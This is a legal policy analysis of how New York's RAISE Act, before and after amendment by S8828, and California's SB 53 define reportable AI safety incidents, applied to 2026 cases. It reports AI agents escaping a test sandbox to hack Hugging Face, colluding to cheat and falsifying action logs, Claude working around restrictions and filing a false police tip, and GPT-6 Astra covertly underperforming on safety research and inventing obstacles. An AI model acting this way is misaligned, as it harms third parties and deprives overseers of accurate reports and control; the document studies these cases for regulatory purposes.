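Under the New York State Senate's amending bill, S8828, the 72-hour reporting period starts either when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The bill does not specify which governs if these happen on different days.

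The deadline very probably runs from the earlier date, that of reasonable belief, although a developer could argue that it runs from the developer's own determination. On that reading, a company could postpone the deadline for as long as it kept investigating, and the rule on reasonable belief would have no effect.

Reasonable belief is an objective test. The reporting period starts once the developer has learned facts that would convince a sensible person that an incident has occurred, even if its staff have not drawn that conclusion. A company that keeps few logs or leaves customers' complaints unread may never learn those facts, in which case the period would not start. The Act also does not specify whose knowledge counts. An engineer may see the key log entry days before any manager does, and a cautious company would count from when the engineer saw it.

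California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", according to CounselStack's copy of SB 53. A developer might claim that it discovers an incident only once it is sure that one occurred, which would widen the gap between California's deadline and New York's.

### Emergencies

If a developer finds that a critical safety incident is putting people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. DIGIT will often not be the appropriate authority, because it cannot take emergency action such as evacuating a building.

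S8828 makes the 72-hour rule "subject to" the emergency rule, which could mean that a call to the police replaces the report to DIGIT. More likely, the developer must make both reports, since DIGIT might otherwise never hear about the most urgent cases.

The emergency rule covers only events that are already critical safety incidents, which leaves a large gap. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, and the developer then sees messages in which they plan to use the model in a poisoning the next day. Nobody has been hurt yet, so the amended text requires neither a 24-hour nor a 72-hour report. A responsible company would call the police anyway, and another law might require it to. Under the original text, the theft would almost certainly have met the evidence condition, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report it.

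### One incident, two deadlines

Suppose a frontier model runs the pumps at a chemical plant in Buffalo. On 4 March 2027 it ignores repeated commands to stop, causing a spill that burns a worker. This is a loss of control that causes bodily injury, so the developer must report it to both states.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 March | The spill burns the worker, but the developer does not know | No clock yet | No clock yet |
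| Monday 8 March, 2 p.m. | The plant sends the developer its logs and an account of the injury | The 72 hours start | The 15 days start, if this counts as discovery |
| Tuesday 9 March, 9 a.m. | Engineers find that the model is still ignoring commands and workers are in danger | The 24 hours start | The 24 hours start |
| Wednesday 10 March, 9 a.m. | | Last moment to warn an authority | Last moment to warn an authority |
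| Thursday 11 March, 2 p.m. | | Report due at DIGIT | |
| Monday 15 March | The developer completes its investigation and formally determines that this was an incident | It may amend its report | The 15 days start, if discovery requires certainty |
| Tuesday 23 March | | | Report due, counting from 8 March |
| Tuesday 30 March | | | Report due, counting from 15 March |

DIGIT would get its report at least 12 days before California's deadline, but that report would be less detailed because on 11 March the developer does not yet know why the model ignored the commands. By 23 March the developer knows the cause and can explain it in its report to California.

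New York addresses this problem by letting a developer amend its report. The developer "may file" an amended report if it learns more after the first one, but it doesn't have to. A company that finds an embarrassing cause on 15 March can therefore keep it from DIGIT, unless DIGIT adopts a rule requiring information after an incident, as S8828 allows.

### A duty for all, a penalty for some

Every frontier developer must report, but the attorney general can seek the civil penalty only from large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. EconoTimes draws the same distinction, which is easy to miss because the Act puts the duty and the penalty in different sections.

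The difference matters most for a well-funded startup with little revenue. If it spends $150 million on training a frontier model and earns $50 million a year, it counts as a frontier developer but not a large one. Under the original text, it would have risked a penalty of up to $10 million for failing to report a safety incident. It must still report under the amended text, but faces no civil penalty if it doesn't.

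Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company can also remain exempt from the penalty for months after it passes the threshold. A company with revenue of $200 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 becomes a large developer only on 1 January 2028, so it faces no civil penalty for failing to report an incident in November 2027.

The court sets a large developer's penalty according to the severity of the violation. The $1 million maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest companies. The threat of a lawsuit and the resulting publicity may therefore deter large developers more than the penalty.

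The Act does not let victims sue a developer for violating it, but it preserves their rights under other laws. An injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence claim against a developer of any size.

### What the state can learn without an incident report

Large developers must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Narayan (2026) explains in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that internal use matters because companies often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

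These summaries can cover events that the definition excludes, such as a model openly switching off its monitor during in-house programming. Such an event ought to affect the company's next assessment of the risk and so reach DIGIT in the next summary.

The summaries are an imperfect substitute for incident reports. DIGIT might not learn of an event in early January until the end of March. The developer summarizes its own assessment and could reduce the event to a sentence. The summaries also don't have to cover a theft of weights by outsiders, because the danger there comes from the thieves' use of the model, not the company's.

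A large developer may ask for a different schedule, but DIGIT has to agree to it. In California, the developer sets its own schedule and only has to tell the state in writing, according to the text of SB 53 on Cal OES's reporting page.

Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, the plan for handling catastrophic risks. Among other things, it must describe in detail how the company protects unreleased weights and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The framework describes practices, so readers won't learn about a recent break-in from it. But the attorney general can seek a penalty if a company doesn't follow its framework. If a company promised in its framework to tell the authorities about every theft of weights, breaking that promise would be a violation even if the theft hurt nobody. A large developer also risks a penalty if it tries to avoid triggering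 the reporting deadline by not looking for incidents, because its framework must explain how it looks for them.

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, although here too only large developers face the penalty. A company could break this rule by publicly denying a theft of dangerous weights, but not by keeping quiet about it.

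Members of the public can also report incidents. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), a local radio station's account of the state's plans, describes these incidents as "suspected". DIGIT must review what developers send but only "may" review what the public sends. The public's channel uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, so it mainly serves to catch incidents that a developer missed or concealed. An employee could still write to DIGIT about a theft that has hurt nobody, but DIGIT would not have to read the letter.

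Reports from outsiders are particularly useful for models whose weights anyone can download. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that the developer of such a model cannot easily see what goes wrong when others run it. They want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. Under the amended text, a hospital or bank that runs somebody else's model may report an incident but does not have to.

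Employees in New York can also report to the state attorney general. According to Spangler, Attorney General James's office issued an alert in September 2026 about its whistleblower portal for technology workers who know of dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. That description covers more than the Act's definition of an incident.

California's SB 53 includes whistleblower protections, which the amended RAISE Act lacks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the California law protects employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, but does not require the company to report such a danger to the state.

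### Reporting under a federal standard

S8828 allows DIGIT to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to New York's reporting rule. The federal standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses the federal standard declares this to DIGIT and then satisfies New York's rule by meeting that standard.

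A developer that chooses this option must still send DIGIT a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to the federal authorities, and a breach of the federal standard also counts as a violation of New York's Act. Because DIGIT can designate guidance, an otherwise voluntary federal document could become binding on a developer that chose it.

A stricter federal standard might give New York more reports than its own definition does. If the federal government required reports of all thefts of frontier model weights, a developer using this option would arguably have to send DIGIT copies of reports on thefts that had hurt nobody. The developer could avoid this by staying with New York's rule, so the option would give the state more information only if developers found it more convenient to follow one set of rules than two.

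### Who sees the reports

Incident reports are exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law, so a journalist or a rival company cannot obtain them by request. The same clause exempts assessments of the risks posed by internal use. It cites section 1421 for these, presumably by mistake, since the duty to send summaries of them is in section 1422. Sidley's account of SB 53 describes similar exemptions in California, which also cover reports by employees.

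Keeping reports secret is useful because a report may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company reported an event they have read about in the news, or how the state responded.

DIGIT may pass reports to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Narayan proposes that New York also share reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which would not need a new law.

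DIGIT will publish an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due from 1 January 2028, a year after the Act takes effect. If there are only two or three incidents a year, DIGIT may have to leave out much of the detail to keep the companies anonymous. California's equivalent is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's page *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

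### DIGIT before the Act takes effect

DIGIT opened a portal on 10 November 2026 for large developers to register, which they must do by 1 January 2027. Each must file a statement that discloses its main owners and names three people the state can contact, and must renew it at least every two years. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. California has no such registration, and its SB 53, unlike New York's Act, does not charge developers for the cost of oversight.

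S8828 requires DIGIT to set up a mechanism for reporting incidents that is separate from registration and open to both developers and the public. California's reporting portal already accepts both incident reports and summaries of internal risk.

DIGIT's first full-time employee is its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. In September, WRFA reported that more staff would join over the following weeks and months, and that the Department of Financial Services already had AI and cybersecurity experts working on the Act. The attorney general's new enforcement unit is still hiring too. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit will also handle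 privacy, digital scams and chatbot safety, so it will have to divide its time between the RAISE Act and other work.

As of early December 2026, DIGIT does not appear to have published any rule or guidance on what counts as a critical safety incident, or designated a federal standard. Matias and Zhang argue that reports will be unreliable without agreed standards for describing and analysing incidents. Their summary of the Act partly follows an earlier draft that included regular audits, but this criticism also applies to the amended text. Two developers could face the same loss of control and disagree in good faith about whether it qualifies, so only one would report it to DIGIT.

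## Both definitions applied to events of 2026

New York did not require anyone to report the events below, because neither version of the Act was in force when they happened. This section applies each version as if it had been in force all year. No New York court or agency has applied either definition to these events, so the results are this report's own readings, except where a lawyer or official has expressed a view.

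The amended text covers only models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and companies rarely publish how many operations they used. The original text used the same threshold but added a cost test and made an exception to the threshold for some smaller, distilled models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee of California's Assembly, told a hearing on 10 August that no company had met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). She did not specify which thresholds, but SB 53 has the same computing threshold as New York's law. The readings below assume that the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic now exceed it.

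### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The models were supposed to stay in a test environment without internet access, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took control of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, also took part.

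The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. On 20 July the company connected its models with the attack, and it announced this the next day.

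METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then studied the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's cooperation. They found that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Nobody was hurt and no reported loss came near $1 billion, so the event caused no known critical harm under the original text. It did fit two of the listed kinds of incident. The test environment's isolation was a technical control, and it failed. The agents also acted autonomously, "other than at the request of a user", because OpenAI's researchers had told them to hack only the test's own targets. One agent noted in its written reasoning that its instructions were to attack the target, not Hugging Face.

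The result therefore depends on the evidence condition. Critical harm can arise from a model's conduct if that conduct would be a crime for a person and occurs without meaningful human intervention. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says such an intrusion by a foreign state would likely violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The original text refers instead to New York's penal law, which also includes computer crimes, some of which require intent.

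The event was evidence that OpenAI's models could commit such acts for days without direction. OpenAI had evidently not expected this, since it had restarted the tests only days before, after dealing with an earlier security problem. It later called the event a "warning shot" and evidence that agents could take "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI thus came close to conceding that the event met the evidence condition, so the intrusion was very probably a safety incident.

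State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, similarly told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the event if the governor had signed it. Wiener was referring to several parts of the bill, not only its definition of an incident. But New York's evidence condition is easier to meet than SB 1047's, so any event that met SB 1047's definition should also meet New York's.

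OpenAI could reply that the event showed skill at hacking, not a higher chance of 100 casualties or $1 billion of damage. John Lindsay, who represented the company at the August hearing, said the event combined three conditions that did not represent normal use: the improvised message board, a highly persistent internal model and reduced safeguards. This is a fair point about the models customers use, but the original text also covers a developer's own use of its models. Developers will also keep testing models with reduced safeguards, because that is how they measure what the models can do.

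If the 72 hours ran from 20 July, the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public announcement. But the deadline might have been much earlier, because an OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission during training runs in late May. If that team's knowledge counted as the company's, and if those first signs already met the evidence condition, a report would have been due about six weeks before the attack. The second assumption is doubtful, because nobody then understood how far the behaviour could go.

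Both texts require a link to New York, and the main model's link is also open to dispute. OpenAI never intended to release this internal model, so the company could argue that neither text covered it unless staff or computers in New York were involved. That argument would not work for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers in New York can use. Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, but Sol agents copied private data from Hugging Face, which may be enough to make the event reportable.

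### Hugging Face under the amended text

OpenAI lost control of its agents by any sensible definition, since nobody entitled to direct them knew what they were doing in time to prevent the attack. But the clause on loss of control does not apply, because it requires death or bodily injury and the attack caused neither. The clause on model weights has the same requirement, so it does not apply either, regardless of what the agents could reach on OpenAI's own network.

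The clause on catastrophic risk is harder to rule out. A cyberattack conducted without meaningful human oversight harmed Hugging Face. On the wide reading, the harm need not exceed $1 billion if the attack could foreseeably have done that much damage. The agents had extensive access to a platform that many other companies depend on. Still, they were looking for help with a test, and nobody has published an estimate of what they could have destroyed, so it is doubtful that a risk on that scale had materialized.

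The California State Assembly's briefing paper supports the narrow reading. It describes SB 53 as covering incidents that result in "death, bodily injury, or more than $1 billion in damages". The paper is weak authority because legislative staff prepared it almost a year after the law passed and it leaves out the deception clause.

That clause comes closest to covering the event. It excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI (2026) said in July that it tested the models to "quantify their cyber capabilities". The researchers wanted to see whether the models could break into target software, not whether they would mislead OpenAI. KQED's report that SB 53 "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running" therefore overstates the exclusion,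 which applies only to the deception clause.

The exclusion probably does not apply to the hacking test, because the researchers had deliberately kept the agents off the internet and so were not trying to produce an escape. OpenAI could argue that such a test naturally encourages a model to get past any obstacle, including the tester's own controls. The exclusion certainly does not cover what agents did in training runs in May and June, because those runs were not evaluations.

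It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI. They had found a way to produce the test's answers without solving its problems, and they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. To hide the cheating, they tried to falsify the records of their own actions. More than 96 transcripts contained deliberately false results, according to Greenblatt. The false results that the investigators saw were all easy to notice, and the investigators found no successful change to the authoritative records for the period they studied, but an unsuccessful attempt can still be a deceptive technique.

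The intrusion probably falls outside the amended definition, mainly because of the agents' purpose. They were trying to get credit for their answers, and the investigators found that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". A scorer decides whether a model has passed a test. It does not restrain the model or check for danger, so fooling it is arguably not an attempt to subvert controls or monitoring.

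There is a good case for the opposite result. OpenAI's records of what its agents do are a form of monitoring, whatever the agents' reason for falsifying them. The scorer also worked on OpenAI's behalf, so misleading it could count as misleading the company. If a court accepted both points, it would only have to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would find that hard to deny because it called the event a warning shot.

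### Whether OpenAI reported the intrusion to California

SB 53 was in force in July and used the same definition as New York's amended text. There is no public record that OpenAI filed an incident report under SB 53, but these reports are confidential, so one could exist. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but this could refer to many kinds of contact.

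The state's position is that OpenAI did not have to file a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said at the August hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports, which described the falsified records in detail. The office later told Mission Local that the law does not require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Neither statement, as Mission Local reports it, deals with deception.

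At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan said a serious cyberattack could escape the law through "gaping holes" if it did less than $1 billion of damage. Mission Local adds that SB 53 did not cover similar events at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to require monitoring for such break-ins while models are being trained or evaluated.

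### Claude's actions on government websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions by Claude, the company's family of models, on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

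In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026).

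Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest, so training Haiku 4.5 may have taken fewer than 10^26 operations. If so, the amended text does not cover the tip, and the original text could have covered it only through the exception for distilled models.

The original text does not expressly limit its entry on failed controls to frontier models, but the reporting duty still would not have covered Haiku. According to Willkie's summary, developers had to report only incidents "affecting the frontier model".

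In July, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the August hearing that one case involved a model that was not a frontier model, and she raised the question of whether SB 53's threshold should be lower.

Even if Haiku 4.5 counts as a frontier model, the false tip to the police alone was probably not a safety incident. A false tip that nobody wanted is autonomous behaviour under the original text. It could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, but it is very little evidence about the chance of 100 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

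The events together are a closer case, because repeated workarounds suggest a tendency that a single one does not. The table illustrates this using the invented starting figures from the disabled-monitor example, on the assumption that a dangerous model is twice as likely as a safe one to produce each workaround.

| Workarounds found | Chance that the model is dangerous | Yearly chance of critical harm |
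|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | About 6 in 100,000 |
| One | About 10% | About 10 in 100,000 |
| Five, if independent | About 63% | About 63 in 100,000 |

The original text refers to incidents one at a time and has no rule on combining them. A developer that found several in one review would have had good reason to judge each in light of the others. Judged this way, the events together arguably met the evidence condition, at least for workarounds by models above the computing threshold. Anthropic's decision to suspend internet access also suggests it had become more worried. The company could answer that the suspension was a precaution, and that a series of events with minimal impact is evidence of low risk.

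The three earlier intrusions would have been stronger evidence. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left an internet connection open, and Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, so Claude might have taken real companies for part of the exercise. To test this, Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm, so a mistake about the setting does not fully explain what the models did.

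Under the amended text, the police tip is clearly not a safety incident, because it injured nobody and Claude deceived the police, not Anthropic. The other workarounds would count as deception only if Claude had hidden them from Anthropic to subvert its controls or monitoring. Anthropic wrote of the three earlier intrusions that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions". Even if Claude did disguise some of the later workarounds, they had so little effect that it would be difficult to show they materially increased catastrophic risk.

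The answer under the amended definition could have been different if the police had believed the tip, gone to the wrong house and broken a resident's arm. If Haiku 4.5 is a frontier model, the state could argue that this was a critical safety incident because a loss of control caused bodily injury. Anthropic would reply that the officers' decisions caused the injury. The broken arm would not change the answer under the original text, because it has no bearing on mass harm.

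Neither version of the Act would have shortened the delay before Anthropic noticed the tip, because the 72-hour reporting period would not yet have started.

### Hidden poor work on safety research

On 4 November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. After staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, OpenAI compared its performance on matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as research on making models more capable. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the underperformance, and the company did not find its exact cause.

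This behaviour fits the original text's entry on autonomous behaviour, because staff had asked for working solutions and the model dropped them without being told to. The monitors' poor performance might also count as a failure of controls, but a monitor has arguably not failed if OpenAI did not design it to detect weak effort.

The evidence was certainly demonstrable, since OpenAI had measured the gap and could compare it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed essentially none. The link to critical harm is less direct. Developers use safety research to find and correct dangerous behaviour, so poor work that looks honest could leave later models more dangerous than the developer believes. A model that hides its objections to one task may also hide other things. Astra's behaviour was probably a safety incident, though the case is weaker than for the Hugging Face intrusion.

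The best objection comes from OpenAI's own explanation. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. A model that is reluctant to help build something dangerous does not obviously make mass harm more likely. But Astra did not refuse openly, which weakens the objection because the researchers could not take its reluctance into account.

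The amended text could cover the behaviour only as deception. Inventing an obstacle is a deceptive technique, and the model used it against OpenAI's staff. Silently doing less work is less clearly deceptive. The exclusion for evaluations does not cover what staff saw during ordinary research, though it presumably covers the matched tasks if OpenAI designed them to bring out the same behaviour. The results of those tasks could still help explain the earlier events.

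The classification depends on whether the model acted to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. A research assignment is neither a control nor monitoring, and doing it badly leaves every existing limit on the model in place. A safeguard that the research might have produced is not yet a control. The link with ethical doubts also suggests that Astra was avoiding the work rather than evading supervision.

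This reading is consistent with another part of the New York State Senate's amending bill, which requires large developers to explain how they manage risks from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. That phrase suggests the drafters were thinking of systems already in operation. On balance, Astra's hidden poor work was probably not a critical safety incident.

The opposite reading is strongest when the assignment is to build or repair a safeguard. Suppose OpenAI had told Astra to fix the monitor that watches Astra, and the model falsely reported that no fix was possible, leaving a real monitor weak. The incident would meet the definition if the model intended to leave the monitor weak and the incident demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk.

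In a broader version of the argument, the staff's review of the model's work counts as monitoring, and the model subverts it by inventing an obstacle. But then almost any lie to a developer about a task would qualify, and the requirement to subvert controls or monitoring would exclude very little.

A report to DIGIT would also be awkward to write because it must give the date of the incident, and OpenAI had found a tendency that grew during training. It could date the occasions that staff had noticed, but each would be weak evidence without the later measurements.

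### A theft of weights with no known injury

The last case is invented. On 5 October 2026, intruders copy the complete weights of a frontier model from a developer's servers in a usable form. The developer discovers the theft the same day. Its earlier tests had shown that the model, without its safeguards, could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Two months later, there is no sign that anyone has run the copy.

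Under the original text, this is a safety incident, and the report is due on 8 October. The developer's logs show that the weights were taken, and its test results show what the thieves could do with them. Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about a model "stolen by a malicious actor", although it does not mention the evidence condition.

The developer's best argument would be that the thief was a rival company with an equally capable model, which took the weights to learn how the developer built them and so gained little new ability to cause mass harm. But a developer will seldom know the thief's identity and motive within 72 hours, and a rival could also lose control of the copy. The developer could also argue that no reasonable precaution would have stopped the thieves, which raises the difficulty discussed earlier with the definition of critical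 harm.

Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, also wanted companies to report serious misuse that involved no theft. Newsio quotes him on a Chinese group's use of Claude for cyberattacks in 2025, which Anthropic chose to make public. "Shockingly, they didn't have to disclose that," he said, adding that the law should require it. The bill's original text might not have required disclosure. The attacks were unauthorized use, but Guru told the August hearing that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people doing the rest. If those people made the important decisions, the campaign was poor evidence that a model would cause mass harm with no meaningful human intervention.

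The amended text does not make the invented theft reportable, because nobody has died or suffered bodily injury.

The state could not get around the injury condition by arguing that an ordinary theft of model weights was itself a catastrophic loss. A catastrophic risk has to involve a frontier model doing something, and here people stole the weights. The theft might otherwise qualify, because the amended text counts intangible property and the weights of a leading model may be worth more than $1 billion.

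The argument would be stronger if a model had copied its own weights to an outside computer, because it would then have evaded its developer's control. But the developer would still have its own copy, and losing exclusive possession of the weights may or may not count as a loss of property. Any fall in the developer's share price would not count.

### Results under each text

Officials have given a view only on the Hugging Face intrusion, and only under Californian laws. The other results are the author's readings.

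| Event | Text | Result | Deciding element | Strongest contrary reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Original | Very probably a safety incident | Evidence condition | The test conditions were unusual and the damage was limited |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Amended | Probably not; a California official said it did not meet SB 53's threshold | Purpose of the deception | Falsifying records of the agents' actions subverts monitoring |
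| Claude's false police tip | Original | Probably not alone; arguable for the whole group of events | Evidence condition, if the model is covered | Any evidence of a tendency to work around restrictions is enough |
| Claude's false police tip | Amended | No | No injury, and Claude did not deceive Anthropic | None for the tip; Claude may have hidden other workarounds |
| Hidden poor work on safety research | Original | Probably a safety incident | Evidence condition | Reluctance to do ethically doubtful work does not make mass harm more likely |
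| Hidden poor work on safety research | Amended | Probably not | Purpose of the deception | Lying about work on a safeguard subverts the developer's controls |
| Invented theft of weights | Original | Safety incident | Evidence condition | The thief may gain no new ability to cause mass harm |
| Invented theft of weights | Amended | No | Injury condition | The theft is a loss of property worth over $1 billion |

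## Should a reportable incident require harm?

A theft of dangerous model weights that has hurt nobody was a safety incident under the original text but is not a critical safety incident under the amended one. The result is probably the same for the Hugging Face intrusion. Waiting for an injury matters little if the state only wants to respond to accidents, but it is a defect if the state wants incident reports to serve as warnings, because it would miss most of them.

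Supporters of the narrower definition argue that it gives companies the same rule in every state, tells them clearly when to report, spares the state trivial reports and leaves it with less confidential information to protect. Supporters of a wider definition answer that warnings are most useful before anyone is hurt, and that the amended Act's findings describe reporting as a way to notice danger early.

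### One rule in every state

Companies prefer a single definition because it gives their staff less to learn and their lawyers less to argue about. The industry group Tech:NYC used this argument for matching California's law. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes the same argument about the definition of a frontier model, warning that compliance will become harder if five or ten more states each write their own.

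Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, closely follows the definitions in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the Illinois law also requires a yearly independent audit.

KPMG (2026) suggests that because three large states are moving in the same direction, their rules could become a "de facto" national standard. But the rules already differ. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls the amended Act "another unique state standard", citing its 72-hour deadline.

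Two reporting duties also seldom conflict. A developer can check every event against both the narrow and the wide definition, and send the extra reports only to the state that requires them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to comply with the strictest common standard anyway. A wider definition in New York would therefore give companies some extra legal work on borderline events, but they could still comply with both states' rules.

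Other governments already receive or want reports of events that injured nobody. OpenAI notified European Union authorities of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. In October a White House task force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It also put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches and hacks (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

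California may not keep its own definition for long either. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake that the law did not cover the OpenAI attack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it. OpenAI wants monitoring during training and evaluation, which would reveal more incidents but would not widen the definition. If California drops its injury condition, the argument for uniformity will favour dropping New York's too.

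### Clear triggers

An injury is usually easy to recognize, but people can disagree about whether a risk has increased. That vagueness matters in a law with penalties, because it is unfair to fine a company for misjudging a rule that nobody could have applied with confidence.

Experience with another reporting law supports this concern. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares a federal proposal that uses the term "critical safety incident" with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Four years after Congress passed that law, the incidents that companies must report under it still have no settled definition.

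In Europe, frontier developers' duty to report serious incidents also depends on one disputed definition, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and LawAI thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

The evidence condition in New York's original text was clear enough to enforce in plain cases, such as the theft of a model that the developer's own tests had shown to be dangerous, but not in the many cases where a user gets past a safeguard and learns something mildly dangerous. Without a baseline, a minimum increase in risk or official guidance, a judge might well have hesitated to impose a penalty of up to $10 million.

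Lawmakers could have fixed much of this without requiring an injury. They could have covered only material increases in risk over the developer's latest written assessment and left DIGIT to explain the rest.

The amended definition has its own uncertainties. Its injury condition makes the duty to report stolen weights harder to apply, because a developer may never learn whether the stolen copy contributed to an injury. California's July 2025 draft had no such condition and was clearer on this point than either New York text. Clarity is a good reason to describe reportable events precisely, but lawmakers can do that without requiring harm.

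John Bailey, who wrote the AEI report, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. He is arguing for disclosure over detailed regulation, which is compatible with either definition. But the same reasoning counts against a closed list of incidents, since the next danger may not resemble any of the four kinds lawmakers chose in 2025.

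### Fewer trivial reports

DIGIT is a new office with a small staff, and important reports could get lost among many minor ones. The risk depends on how many reports arrive. In one hypothetical case, a wider definition produces 300 reports a year and each takes two hours to review, for a total of 600 hours, or about a third of one employee's year. In another, cautious companies report every successful attempt to trick a model and send 30,000 reports a year, which would take more than 30 employees to review.

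The original text could have led to either result. Requiring a material increase in risk would reduce the number of reports, as would letting companies report repeated minor events together. An injury requirement would also reduce the number, but it selects events badly, because it would cover a broken foot caused by a warehouse vehicle but not the theft of a model able to help with a biological weapon.

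The bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, answered complaints about the burden differently. In *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (New York State Senate, 2025), they pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI. In their view, this undercut the claim that leading developers could not operate under such safeguards. This counters the general complaint that safety rules are unworkable, but it is less persuasive about the incident definition, because a company can accept a duty to report and still dispute which events it covers, as the RubyGems case suggests.

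### Less sensitive information held by the state

A report filed early may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. Someone who broke into DIGIT's systems could use the report to attack the developer or its competitors. A narrower definition reduces this danger because the state receives fewer such reports.

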